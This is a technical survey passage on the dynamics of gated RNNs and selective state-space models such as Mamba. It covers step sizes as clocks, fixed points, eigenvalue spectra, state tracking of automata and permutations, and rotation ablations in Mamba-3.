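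Pauses are the easiest case. If g_t is 0 on every blank and 1 on every character, the state does not change during the blanks, and the network matches an ordinary one reading the text without them. Other changes of speed work only approximately. Suppose a unit holds 1 and its candidate stays at 0 while one unit of time passes. In continuous time, the unit ends at 0.368. Four steps with g = 0.25 leave 0.316, two steps with g = 0.5 leave 0.25, and one step with g = 1 leaves 0. Treating the gate value as elapsed time is therefore most accurate when the gate opens only slightly at each step. As Tallec and Ollivier note, a gated network can handle input that has been slowed down, but not input in which events happen too fast for its steps.

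They tested the argument on a task whose only difficulty was speed, in which a network of 64 units had to output the previous character of a random sequence. When every character was repeated the same number of times, or followed by the same number of blanks, both the gated network and a network that learned a constant rate for each unit reached zero loss. This agrees with the derivation, since a constant rate is enough to handle a uniform slowdown.

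The gate's bias sets the default speed of the dynamics. Tallec and Ollivier proposed initialising an LSTM's forget gate with a bias of log(T − 1), where T is the number of steps the unit should remember, and its input gate with the negative of that bias. With no other input, the forget gate's value is then 1 − 1/T. For T = 500, the bias is 6.2 and the gate's value is 0.998. The customary bias of 1 gives a value of 0.73, which corresponds to a memory of about four steps. Networks initialised with T drawn at random, up to the longest expected delay, did much better than those with the standard initialisation at copying symbols after 500 or 2,000 steps and at adding two numbers in sequences of 200 or 750 steps.

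### Mamba's step size as a clock

In Mamba-1, the clock does not need small steps. The transition exp(Δ_t A) is the exact solution of dh/dτ = A h over a time Δ_t, and A is the same at every token. Two transitions therefore combine into one, exp(Δ_2 A) exp(Δ_1 A) = exp((Δ_1 + Δ_2) A). If a run of n tokens writes nothing to a channel, then

h_n = exp(A (Δ_1 + … + Δ_n)) h_0

Four steps of size 0.25 now leave the channel in exactly the same state as one step of size 1. The state moves along a single curve determined by A and h_0, and the sum of the step sizes gives its position on that curve.

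For example, suppose a channel has two modes, A = (−1, −4), which both start at 1. Two filler tokens each have a step size of 0.05, and a strong token has a step size of 2.

| Token | Δ | Total Δ | First mode | Second mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Filler | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.951 | 0.819 |
| Filler | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.905 | 0.670 |
| Strong | 2 | 2.10 | 0.122 | 0.0002 |

In every row, the second mode equals the first mode raised to the fourth power, because its decay rate is four times as large. Without writes, no text can bring this channel to (0.5, 0.5), because the second mode has fallen to 0.0625 by the time the first reaches 0.5. The order of the tokens does not affect the final state. If the strong token came first, the state would drop to (0.135, 0.0003) at once and still finish at (0.122, 0.0002).

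The text determines the step sizes, but the weights that compute them stay fixed, as *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

Part of this regularity still holds when tokens write to the state. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (Humphries and Midgley, 2026) shows that each mode contracts at a constant rate if time is measured by the accumulated step size, ΣΔ. In a mode with decay rate λ, the gap between two copies that read the same input therefore shrinks by a factor of exp(−λ ΣΔ).

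The clock also helps prove the layer is stable. A system that switches between matrices can diverge even if each matrix on its own would make the state decay. In *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) rule this out for Mamba by treating the layer as one fixed continuous-time system that the model samples at uneven intervals. They prove that bounded inputs give bounded outputs.

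### What gates do to resting states

If the input only sets the speed, it should not change where the state comes to rest. For a GRU's update gate, this is true, because every fixed point equals its own candidate. The fixed points under a constant input x therefore solve

h = tanh(U_h (r ⊙ h) + W_h x + b_h)

Finding these states in a large network requires a numerical search, but the equation shows that they depend on r but not on z. Can and colleagues point out that the reset gate rescales the columns of U_h, so it can change which fixed points exist.

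One unit with U_h = 2, no bias and no input to the candidate shows both effects. With the reset gate at 1, the fixed-point equation is h = tanh(2h), which has solutions 0, 0.957 and −0.957. With the reset gate at 0.4, it is h = tanh(0.8h), whose only solution is 0, so the unit can no longer store a sign. Changing the update gate alters only how quickly the unit approaches these values. If neither gate depends on the state, the time constant near 0.957 is about 2 tokens with z = 0.5 and about 119 with z = 0.99.

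The update gate can, however, determine whether a fixed point attracts nearby states. Set U_h = −2 and r = 1, so that zero is the only fixed point. The recurrent Jacobian there is z − 2(1 − z). When z is 0.5, it equals −0.5 and nearby states settle to zero. When z is 0.2, it equals −1.4 and nearby states overshoot zero by more at each step. The continuous-time version of this unit settles at any speed, so the instability comes from time steps that are too long.

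A Mamba mode has exactly one fixed point for each constant input, and it approaches that point from every starting state. With decay rate λ and a constant write Bu, where u is the channel's input, the zero-order hold described earlier gives

h = exp(−λΔ) h + (1 − exp(−λΔ)) Bu/λ

The solution, h = Bu/λ, does not contain Δ, so two inputs with the same Bu but different step sizes lead to the same resting state at different speeds.

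The released code for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 writes Δ Bu instead. Humphries and Midgley show that this multiplies the resting state by λΔ / (1 − exp(−λΔ)), which is always above 1. For A = −1 and Bu = 1, the mode should rest at 1, but it rests at about 1.05 when Δ = 0.1 and about 1.58 when Δ = 1. The factor is larger for faster modes. With the same write and A = −4, the mode should rest at 0.25, but it rests at about 0.30 when Δ = 0.1 and about 1.02 when Δ = 1. The ratio between the two modes' resting states is 4 to 1 under the exact rule, but about 1.6 to 1 under the released rule at Δ = 1. The step size in a released model therefore also affects the resting state, although the effect is small when λΔ is small.

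### Gates in large random networks

One can no longer solve the dynamics by hand when many units interact, but if the weights are random, the eigenvalues of the recurrent Jacobian follow simple laws. Can and colleagues draw each recurrent weight in a GRU's candidate state from a normal distribution with variance a_h²/N, where N is the number of units. At the zero state with no input, the eigenvalues then fill a disc in the complex plane with centre z and radius (1 − z) r a_h.

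The rightmost point of this disc is z + (1 − z) r a_h, and the zero state is stable if this is below 1. Subtracting z from both sides and dividing by 1 − z reduces the condition to r a_h < 1, so stability here depends on the reset gate r but not on the update gate z. Increasing z pulls all the eigenvalues towards 1, which slows the dynamics. With a_h = 1 and r = 0.5, the disc runs from 0.25 to 0.75 when z = 0.5 and from 0.85 to 0.95 when z = 0.9, and the longest time constant rises from about 3.5 tokens to about 19.5.

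Away from the zero state, the gates depend on the network's activity and the spectrum changes shape, but each gate's role remains similar. In the GRU, the spectral radius (the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue) grows roughly with the square root of the strength of the weights into the reset gate. In the LSTM, the forget gate is mainly responsible for clustering eigenvalues near 1, which produce slow modes. All the gates affect the spectral radius, and the input and output gates control much of it.

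Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, study a related network in continuous time, where the update gate multiplies the state's whole rate of change. As this gate becomes more like an on-off switch, the state almost stops changing along a growing share of its directions. In the limit, if the remaining directions are stable, the network can hold a graded value along a line attractor. Earlier models needed symmetric weights or finely tuned parameters to do this, but the gated network does it over a wide range of settings.

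Their output gate scales what each unit sends to the others, much as the GRU's reset gate does. Through this gate, an input can change the kind of motion, not just its speed. A constant input can abruptly push some stable networks into chaos, a state of irregular activity in which small differences grow.

These networks are untrained and receive either no input or a constant one, so someone studying a trained network still has to measure which slow modes it has and how they behave as the input varies.

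### Decay rates in a trained Mamba model

One such measurement is easy to make in a trained Mamba layer, because the layer's rates have two parts. Chae (2026), in *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures*, compares the intrinsic and effective rates in Mamba-370M. The intrinsic rates are the magnitudes of the entries of A, which one can read from the weights without any input text. The effective rates are the intrinsic rates multiplied by the step sizes that the model computes as it processes text. The comparison does not depend on Chae's wider physical theory.

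In the layer that Chae examined most closely, the intrinsic rates run from about 10⁻⁵ to above 10⁴, and the effective rates on texts of up to 512 tokens run from about 10⁻⁷ to above 10⁴. The effective range extends further at the slow end because most of the step sizes are small. A rate of 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a time constant of 10 million tokens, so such a mode hardly decays over 512 tokens. The intrinsic rates in the other 47 layers have similarly broad distributions.

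As Chae puts it, selection rescales the existing modes and does not create new ones. The distribution of effective rates also stabilizes as the text gets longer, with its broad shape already clear after 32 to 64 tokens. This distribution pools all modes and tokens, so a particular mode may still retain its content at one token and lose it at the next.

Chae also computes the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of the complete Mamba block, and their distribution differs from both of the others. These eigenvalues do not measure memory between tokens. No output depends on later tokens, so the Jacobian is block-triangular, and its eigenvalues are those of the diagonal blocks, which describe how each token's output depends on that same token's input. The effective rates are the relevant quantity for memory in the state.

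### Slowing the clock to preserve a memory

Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, work out what a variable clock does for memory. They measure how sensitive the state at token t is to an earlier input at token j. For a mode with decay rate λ, this sensitivity is proportional to

exp(−λ (Δ_{j+1} + … + Δ_t))

A time-invariant layer has a constant step size, so sensitivity falls by the same factor at every token. In a selective layer, sensitivity also generally decays exponentially, but smaller steps can slow the decay. If λ times the sum of the step sizes never exceeds c, the decay factor never falls below e^(−c), however long the text. To keep 90% of a memory over 1,000 tokens in a mode with λ = 1, the step sizes must add up to no more than 0.105, an average of about 0.0001 per token.

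In the released layer, Δ also multiplies each write, so tokens with such tiny steps add little to the state unless the write vector or the channel's input is large enough to compensate.

An input-dependent step size can also turn smooth exponential decay into a sharp cut-off. Huang and colleagues analyse a simplified layer in which only the step size depends on the input, and the step size does not scale the writes. One very large step erases everything before it, and near-zero steps afterwards keep everything that follows at almost full weight. By combining three such cut-offs, the layer can approximate a Haar wavelet, a function that is 1 on one interval, −1 on the next and 0 elsewhere. As the number of modes grows, the layer's error on functions with a fixed number of jumps falls exponentially, while the error they give for a time-invariant layer falls only in proportion to one over the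 number of modes.

To test this, they trained small models without convolution or an output gate to report the fifth token of a 50-token sequence. A selective layer scored 100% when its input included each token's position and 8% when it didn't. A time-invariant layer scored 8% to 9% either way. The selective layer needed the position because its step size depends only on its current input, and the fifth token looks like any other. In successful selective models across several such tasks, the retention factors were mostly near 0 before the target token and near 1 from that token onwards, so the dynamics were fast until the target arrived and then almost stopped. Successful time-invariant models had to keep their retention factors near 1 throughout, which preserved irrelevant tokens too.

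### Where a single clock is not enough

Each channel in a Mamba-1 layer computes its own step size, so two channels with A = −1 that start at 1 can end at (0.135, 0.905) after one text and (0.905, 0.135) after another. Together, they can reach a region of states instead of a curve. The weights still strongly constrain the dynamics. A layer of Mamba-370M has 2,048 channels with 16 modes each, so at each token 2,048 step sizes govern the decay of 32,768 state components.

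Huang and colleagues also describe a task that is poorly suited to having one step size per channel. For each token, the model must report what followed that token's most recent earlier appearance. If the layer stores each answer in a separate mode, it must clear one mode when a token recurs and leave the others alone, but in Mamba-1 all the modes in a channel share a step size. Their variant gives each mode its own step size, shared across channels. They construct an exact one-layer solution for this variant, and the trained variant did as well as Mamba or better at every model size they tried.

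In a GRU, updating units at different speeds can change which resting state the network reaches, even though it doesn't move the fixed points. For example, suppose two units inhibit each other, with candidates tanh(−2h_2) for the first and tanh(−2h_1) for the second. The network has two stable resting states, (0.957, −0.957) and (−0.957, 0.957). If it starts at (0.5, 0.5) and the first token opens only the first unit's gate, that unit jumps to −0.762. If both gates then stay open, the network settles at (−0.957, 0.957). If the first token opens only the second unit's gate instead, the network settles at the other state. If the units instead shared one small gate value, they would stay equal and approach zero.

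If the gate depends on the state, a small disturbance to the state also changes the gate. Livi (2025), in *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, derives the recurrent Jacobian for a network in which all units share one such gate. In that network, the change in the gate shifts the new state along n − h, the direction in which it was already moving, so the state moves slightly faster or slower. When each unit has its own gate, the disturbance can change every gate by a different amount, and the resulting shift can take the state off its path. Even with a shared gate, the change in speed matters if the text is changing, because the disturbed and undisturbed copies of the network will have reached different points when the next word arrives.

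Writes move even a single Mamba channel off its curve. In the two-mode example, the state after the fillers was (0.905, 0.670). If the second filler also adds 0.3 to the second mode, the state becomes (0.905, 0.970), which is off the original curve. According to *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, A is fixed, but the write vector varies with the token. Different tokens can therefore add to the two modes in different proportions.

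Once tokens write to the state, differences in speed also affect its content, but the effect is bounded. Humphries and Midgley compare two runs of one mode that begin in the same state and have the same targets Bu/λ, all between −M and M. Under the exact zero-order hold, if the step sizes in the two runs never differ by more than 10%, the states never differ by more than 0.2M, at any sequence length. The error stays bounded because a step long enough to add a large error also erases much of the error from earlier steps. No bound below 0.095M is possible, because they construct runs whose gap comes arbitrarily close to that value. In these runs the target alternates between M and −M, and one run takes its longer steps towards M while the other takes them towards −M. For the released update, the corresponding guarantee also requires an upper limit on the step size.

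The account also fails when the input controls rotation, as it does in Mamba-3. Two texts with the same total decay can leave a stored pair of components pointing in different directions, because the input sets the angle through which the pair turns. Liang and Song describe this angle as an additional degree of freedom. If the pair instead turned at a fixed rate as it decayed, its state would follow a spiral determined by the weights, and a clock reading would still give its position.

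### Moving the input dependence to the decay rates

In *TIDES*, Soydan, Bessa and colleagues (2026) propose a layer that sets Δ to the actual time between observations, such as the hours between two blood tests, rather than computing it from the input. The layer computes each mode's decay rate from the input, along with the write and read vectors, but keeps each mode's oscillation rate fixed.

For a single mode, changing the decay rate or the step size Δ can produce the same decay, since only their product matters. For several modes, the difference is large. With Δ = 1, one token might set two rates to 1 and 4, taking the state (1, 1) to (0.368, 0.018), and another might set them to 3 and 0.5, taking it to (0.050, 0.607). Changing only a shared step size could not produce both results, because it scales both rates by the same factor. The single-mode equivalence may explain why Lahoti and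 colleagues saw little difference when they computed A from the input in Mamba-3, where each head has only one decay rate at a time.

Soydan and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a simulated row of 40 detectors that light up when a flash hits them and then fade. The detectors lie in three zones with different fading rates, and the time between observations varies between sequences. A time-invariant layer could not reproduce all three rates at once. A Mamba-like layer that received the time gap as an extra input fitted the gaps in its training data, but its error rose sharply on gaps outside that range. TIDES handled both the zones and the new gaps. The task suits TIDES, since the detectors fade according to the kind of equation built into the layer. On six standard time-series datasets, TIDES averaged 66.1% accuracy against 64.7% for Mamba-3, a small lead given that its results on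 individual datasets varied by two to six points between runs.

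## What a chain of input-chosen transitions can compute

In a layer that is linear in its state, the weights define a function that maps each input to a matrix, and the text determines which of these matrices multiply the state and in what order. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are only two matrices, and every text multiplies the state by some product of them, ignoring what each token adds to the state. An analyst can work out what these products can do by examining the two matrices, without any text.

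Researchers often judge such layers by which finite automata they can imitate. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (Terzić, Menet et al., 2025) describes how to turn any automaton into a linear layer. Each state gets its own unit vector, and each symbol gets a matrix that maps every state's vector to the vector of the next state. An automaton with N states needs a vector with N components, and no input term has to be added to it. For a light switch, which has two states, the matrix for "press" swaps the two components. Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the −1 corresponds to the difference between the components, which changes sign at every press.

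### Checking the transitions of a trained layer

Running this analysis on a trained layer starts with recording the transition at many occurrences of each token or class of tokens, such as digits. The size of each eigenvalue gives the retention, its sign or angle shows whether the token flips or rotates the state, and the eigenvectors show the directions the transition acts on. The next step is to compute the commutator, A_1 A_2 − A_2 A_1, for pairs of tokens. It is zero if the order of the two transitions makes no difference.

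For some layers, the design already settles part of the answer. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 transitions are diagonal with positive entries, so they always commute. Mamba-3 turns the same pairs of components at every token, so its transitions commute too, and only the angles and decays need measuring. In Gated DeltaNet, the commutator depends on the keys. If c is the cosine of the angle between two keys, its size (the root of the sum of its squared entries) is

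α_1 α_2 β_1 β_2 |c| √(2(1 − c²))

This is zero when the keys are parallel or perpendicular and largest when they are 45° apart.

Terzić and colleagues point out that a time-varying layer has an equivalent diagonal form only if a single change of coordinates makes all its transitions diagonal, which requires them all to commute. If they don't, one token's transition mixes directions that another's keeps separate, so the layer has no fixed set of independent modes.

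### Decays, sign flips and rotations

A transition with positive decays can shrink a component but never change its sign. This is enough to implement a memory that tokens can overwrite, since a token can shrink the old value almost to zero and add a new one. In 2024, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn showed that stacked Mamba layers can simulate every automaton that does not have to count modulo a fixed number.

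The simplest cyclic task is parity, determining whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) gives a solution whose state has one component. Each 1 in the input multiplies the state by −1, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. If the state starts at 1, the input 1, 1, 0 produces the states −1, 1 and 1, and the final state of 1 means the count is even.

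Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that linear RNNs whose transition matrices have only real, non-negative eigenvalues cannot compute parity at finite precision for texts of arbitrary length. On a text made only of 1s, a layer applies the same matrix at every step. With such eigenvalues, the state eventually settles or grows in one direction, and rounding makes successive states indistinguishable, but parity changes with every 1. A layer could instead add up the 1s and leave a later layer to decide whether the total is odd. However, the total grows without limit, and the later layer would have to learn a function that alternates at every whole number.

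To test the theorem, Grazzi and colleagues replaced each entry s of Mamba's diagonal transition with 2s − 1, which widens its range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. They trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of up to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba's best parity score from three runs rose from 0.000 to 1.000. The same change raised the score of DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule without a decay gate, from 0.017 to 1.000.

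However, the theorem assumes exact multiplication. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) constructs a Gated DeltaNet that has only non-negative eigenvalues but uses rounding errors to track the parity of a string's length. A lack of negative eigenvalues is therefore strong evidence against a parity mechanism, but it isn't proof on real hardware, where multiplication is rounded.

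Counting modulo 3 takes more than sign flips. If a single layer repeatedly applies one matrix with real eigenvalues, its state ends up constant or alternating between two values, but the task requires three. Rotating the state by 120° for each 1 in the input works, because three rotations return it to where it started. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number other than a power of two requires a complex eigenvalue in some transition or product of transitions.

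Rotations in one plane commute, so turning by 40° and then 70° has the same effect as turning by 70° and then 40°. The rotations of a pair of components in Mamba-3 can therefore record the total angle, and so a count, but not the order of the turns.

### Swaps and order

*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a program whose result depends on the order of its steps. Three variables x, y and z start at 0, 1 and 2. The program swaps x with y, then y with z, then x with y again. The values go from (0, 1, 2) to (1, 0, 2), (1, 2, 0) and finally (2, 1, 0), so x ends up holding 2. The first two swaps do not commute, since they produce (1, 2, 0) in the order given and (2, 0, 1) in the reverse order.

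Each swap is a reflection, I − 2vvᵀ, where v is (1/√2, −1/√2, 0) for x and y and (0, 1/√2, −1/√2) for y and z. This is a delta-rule transition with key v, β = 2 and no decay. If x holds 4 and y holds 0, β = 0.5 moves them to 3 and 1, β = 1 makes both 2, and only β = 2 exchanges them. Standard Gated DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so its transitions can pull two values together but not swap them. The two transitions still fail to commute when β = 1, with a commutator of size 0.61, compared with 2.45 when β = 2. A non-zero commutator therefore shows that order affects the state, but not that the layer can track permutations.

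*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that matrices of size n − 1 can represent the permutations of n items, so three items need only two components. In the plane of those two components, the swaps are reflections across lines 60° apart, and two different swaps in a row rotate the plane by 120°. A layer that can reflect along different directions can therefore also count modulo 3, if it can apply two reflections per symbol.

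Grazzi and colleagues tested this on permutations of five items. When each input either swapped two items or changed nothing, a single DeltaNet layer with the wider range learned the task fully, while five layers with the standard range generalised only slightly beyond the training length. When the inputs could be any permutation, every model failed before 30 symbols. When each permutation was spread over four tokens, the five-layer DeltaNet with the wider range worked up to about 50 permutations. Mamba did poorly in all these tests, even with negative values, because its transitions still commute. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) describes a network with negative and complex eigenvalues that could not solve permutation tasks, and concludes that how a layer mixes its components matters more than its eigenvalues.

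### Order that comes from the written input

A layer with commuting transitions can still depend on token order, because tokens also write to the state. For example, if token A maps h to 0.5h + 1 and token B maps h to 0.5h, their transitions are identical, but starting from 0, A then B gives 0.5 and B then A gives 1. Appending a constant 1 to the state combines each token's transition and write into one larger matrix, so checking the commutator of these larger matrices includes this effect.

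Shakerinava and colleagues prove that writes cannot make up for the missing matrices when the task is to track permutations. A single diagonal layer, even one with complex entries and any written input, can track a group of reversible operations at finite precision only if the operations all commute. Components that shrink, grow or drift are of no use over long texts, which leaves components that rotate about a centre. If two tokens rotate a component about different centres, some sequence of tokens moves the state steadily away from where it started. For example, h → −h flips the state about 0 and h → 2 − h flips it about 1. Applying the first and then the second gives h + 2, so repeating the pair makes the state grow without limit. The layer can therefore use writes to store the most recent value, but not to track the result of a long series of swaps.

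Writes can also hide a mechanism that a network has learned in its transitions. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, trained networks whose transitions are products of reflections to follow one item through a series of permutations. On permutations of five items, the networks had a median accuracy of 100% at the 32nd symbol, where training sequences ended, but 20% at the 512th. When Howe set the written input to zero without retraining, accuracy at the 512th symbol rose to 99%. The reflections were already correct, and the writes had added an error that mattered only in long sequences.

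An analyst can reproduce this test with one line of code, but it has limits. Removing the writes restored 18 of 20 networks across four tasks when each transition had exactly as many reflections as the hardest permutation required, which is one for a swap and four for a cycle of five items. With more reflections than necessary, it restored only one or two networks in five on parity. Networks counting modulo 3 usually drifted even when trained without writes. As Howe notes, writes in a language model carry content, so removing them would destroy that content along with the error.

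### What a second layer adds

Two diagonal layers can track the permutations of three items, but one cannot. In a construction by Shakerinava and colleagues, the first layer keeps a sign that flips at every swap. When a token cycles the three items, the second layer rotates its state by 120° in a direction set by the first layer's sign. A cycle followed by a swap leaves the layers at −1 and +120°, while the reverse order leaves them at −1 and −120°.

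Within each layer, all the transitions commute. Input order still affects the result because the second layer's transition depends on the first layer's state, which it receives as input. In the check described above, this dependence would appear as two clusters of angles for the same token, at +120° and −120°. Averaging each token's matrices would hide the clusters, so the spread across occurrences matters as much as the mean.

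Training rarely finds this solution. Shakerinava and colleagues trained several diagonal models on sequences of up to 60 symbols, and none of the two-layer versions reached 90% accuracy on 100-symbol sequences in the three-item task. An ordinary nonlinear recurrent network reached that accuracy on 1,000-symbol sequences. When they started one diagonal model close to the known solution, it learned the task and worked on sequences at least four times longer than those in training.

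### A classification by automata

Terzić and colleagues classify transition structures by the automata they can simulate. They consider automata in which every symbol has a reversible effect, and divide them by whether the group these effects generate is solvable, meaning that it can be built up in commutative stages. The group of all permutations of a set is solvable for sets of up to four items but not for sets of five.

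| Transition structure | Examples | Solvable | Non-solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagonal | Mamba | No | No |
| Complex diagonal | Rotating layers | Yes, but may need many layers | No |
| Diagonal plus low rank | Gated DeltaNet, DeltaProduct | Yes, but may need many layers or components | Yes, with the same reservation |
| Dense | SD-SSM | Yes, in one layer | Yes, in one layer |
| Structured sparse | PD-SSM | Yes, in one layer | Yes, in one layer |

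The entry for Gated DeltaNet holds only if its eigenvalues can be negative. Terzić and colleagues report that standard Gated DeltaNet scored 56.6% on parity, where guessing gives 50%, while DeltaNet with eigenvalues allowed to be negative scored 97.2%.

Dense matrices can do everything in the table, but the computation needed to combine them grows with the cube of the number of components. PD-SSM, which Terzić and colleagues propose, avoids this by making each matrix the product of two simple ones. One sends each component's content to a single destination, and the other scales and rotates each component. Multiplying two such products gives another of the same form, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of components. On four automaton tasks, tested on sequences several times longer than those in training, PD-SSM averaged 98.8%, against 60.8% for Mamba and 83.6% for the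 next best model that can process a sequence in parallel. However, it scored about 1% when the inputs were 32 different permutations of five items.

Terzić and colleagues also replaced the last layer of a frozen language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a single trainable recurrent layer, and encoded the automaton's moves as English sentences about travelling, for example by bus or on foot. PD-SSM learned to track parity in this form within 10,000 training steps. The complex diagonal layer can represent the solution but never learned it.

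### Which part of Mamba-3 has to depend on the input

Mamba-3 lets researchers vary the rotation while the rest of the layer still responds to the input. Liang and Song compared versions with input-dependent, fixed and absent rotation. They also asked whether rotation matters in itself or only because it couples two components. To do so, they described each pair of components as the position and speed of a weight on a spring with friction. Within one step, the position H follows

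H″ + 2aH′ + (a² − κ)H = 0

with eigenvalues −a ± √κ. If κ is negative, these are complex and the pair oscillates as it decays, as in Mamba-3. If κ is zero ("critically damped") or between 0 and a² ("overdamped"), the pair decays without oscillating. The two components remain coupled in every case.

The models trained on sequences of up to 160 symbols, and the scores below are for sequences of 224. The scores are accuracies in per cent, scaled so that 0 corresponds to guessing. The arithmetic task is to evaluate expressions without brackets, modulo a fixed number.

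| Version | Parity | Mod 3 | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3, input-dependent rotation | 100.0 | 95.26 | 95.68 |
| Mamba-3, fixed rotation | 4.05 | 0.85 | 25.49 |
| Mamba-3, no rotation | 3.03 | 0.78 | 48.95 |
| Critically damped | 3.22 | 0.32 | 1.97 |
| Overdamped | 3.27 | 0.58 | 81.60 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 36.76 |

To solve parity and Mod 3, the angle by which the state rotates has to depend on the input symbol. Every version in the table computes its step size, write vector and read vector from the input, yet all but one score close to chance on these tasks, so input dependence alone is not enough. A fixed rotation is not enough either, because it turns the state by the same angle on every 0 and every 1, and the total angle then depends only on the number of symbols read.

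The learned angles fit this explanation. In one pair of components from the parity model, a 0 turned the state by 0.50° and a 1 by 179.51°. In a pair from the Mod 3 model, the angles were 0.21° and 119.78°. If the Mod 3 model's answer depended on that pair alone, then on an input of only 1s the state would fall another 0.22° behind an exact 120° turn at each step, and would be halfway to the wrong answer after about 270 symbols. Liang and Song selected these pairs, and others may behave differently.

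The arithmetic scores are harder to interpret. The overdamped version cannot oscillate but reached 81.60%. The version without rotation scored 48.95% here but only 1.49% in a similar test by Lahoti and colleagues. In that test, Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues scored 99.25% and Mamba-3 scored 98.51%, so rotation is not the only mechanism that works.

### Removing rotation from pretrained language models

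Liang and Song then set the rotation angles to zero in blocks of consecutive layers in two pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-3 models, the standard version and a variant called MIMO, which writes and reads several vectors at once. They tested the models on completing factual statements and on LAMBADA, which involves predicting the last word of a passage and requires the wider context. Removing rotation changed factual accuracy only modestly and occasionally improved it. LAMBADA accuracy dropped substantially for many choices of layers, and generally fell further as more layers lost their rotation.

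They also changed the angles in every layer and measured perplexity on books, where a lower value means better prediction. The table gives the factor by which each change multiplied perplexity.

| Change | Standard, 2,000 tokens | Standard, 64,000 tokens | MIMO, 2,000 tokens | MIMO, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angles set to zero | 3.22 | 41.33 | 9.34 | 15.08 |
| Angles reversed | 7.22 | 74.10 | 3.52 | 3.60 |
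| Angles shuffled between pairs | 2.38 | 7.25 | 3.05 | 3.20 |
| Decay rates shuffled between heads | 5.43 | 6.08 | 1.22 | 1.21 |

Removing rotation may do part of its damage by letting successive writes build up in the state. If a layer keeps 99% of its state at each token and writes the same vector every time, the state grows to 100 times that vector. If it also rotates the state by 10° per token, successive writes partly cancel and the state settles at about 5.8 times the vector's size. In the standard model at 64,000 tokens, removing rotation raised the cosine similarity between the retained state and the new write from 0.294 to 0.474, and the typical size of the state from 7.62 to 9.44, or about 24%. In the MIMO model, the size rose from 10.08 to 12.05, or about 20%. These increases in size seem small compared with the rise in perplexity.

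Another part comes from a mismatch between writing and reading. Mamba-3 implements the rotation by turning its write and read vectors. Liang and Song removed the rotation from the standard model for the last 100 tokens of a long text. Perplexity rose ninefold when they removed it from only the write vectors, twelvefold when they removed it from only the read vectors, and twofold when they removed it from both.

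The interventions show that these trained models rely on their angles, but they do not show that language modelling needs rotation. Liang and Song also trained models from scratch without rotation, and the models' perplexity stayed stable far beyond the training length. On a set of long-context tasks, the 187-million-parameter models scored 9.53 with rotation and 9.76 without it. At 444 million parameters, rotation raised the score from 10.61 to 13.22.

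### From automata to large language models

A language model with suitable transitions may not learn to use them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, in which a model follows variables through up to 64,000 assignments. In the easiest tasks each variable keeps its first value, and in harder ones its value can be replaced, added to or swapped with another variable's. Models with 275 million parameters, trained directly on the swapping tasks with up to 256 assignments, behaved much as the theory predicts. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues generalised to roughly ten times the training length, while the version without them failed as soon as sequences exceeded that length.

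The advantage disappeared after ordinary pretraining. Olmo-3-Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers whose eigenvalues can be negative. Both it and a comparable Transformer performed at chance on the swapping tasks at every length. Four commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well when variables only took new values, but fell to chance on self-referring updates and swaps once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

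It is also unclear how much ordinary text requires this ability. StateBench counted the steps in each real Python function at which altering a variable could change the final output. Many functions had very many such steps, which is typical of tasks that need sign flips, rotations or swaps, and many had very few. Grazzi and colleagues found that allowing negative eigenvalues in a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet improved its predictions on code and mathematics but left its performance on general language tasks about the same.

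## Finding fixed points with the input held constant

An analyst cannot list an LSTM's or GRU's transitions token by token, but can hold the input constant so that the network applies the same map at every step. The analyst can then look for states that this map leaves unchanged and study the nearly linear behaviour around them.

### The search

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced the method that later studies adapted. For a network h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), the steps are:

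1. Choose a reference input x*.
2. Run the network on real sequences and collect several hundred or more of the states it visits.
3. Starting from each of these states, minimise q(h) = ½‖h − F(h, x*)‖², which is half the squared distance the state moves in one step. The weights and x* stay fixed, and the optimiser changes only h.
4. Keep the results for which q is below a small threshold, and merge duplicates.
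5. Compute the recurrent Jacobian at each remaining point. Its eigenvalues give the time constants, and its eigenvectors give the directions in which the state decays, persists or grows.

Running the network until it settles is simpler than minimising q, but it finds only stable fixed points. The tanh unit from the echo-index example, with a recurrent weight of 1.5 and a constant input of 0.15, also has an unstable fixed point near −0.32, between its two stable ones. A run that starts at −0.30 ends at 0.91, and one that starts at −0.35 ends at −0.75. The unstable point is the boundary between these two outcomes. Minimising q can find all three points. In larger networks, many of the unstable points are saddles, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others.

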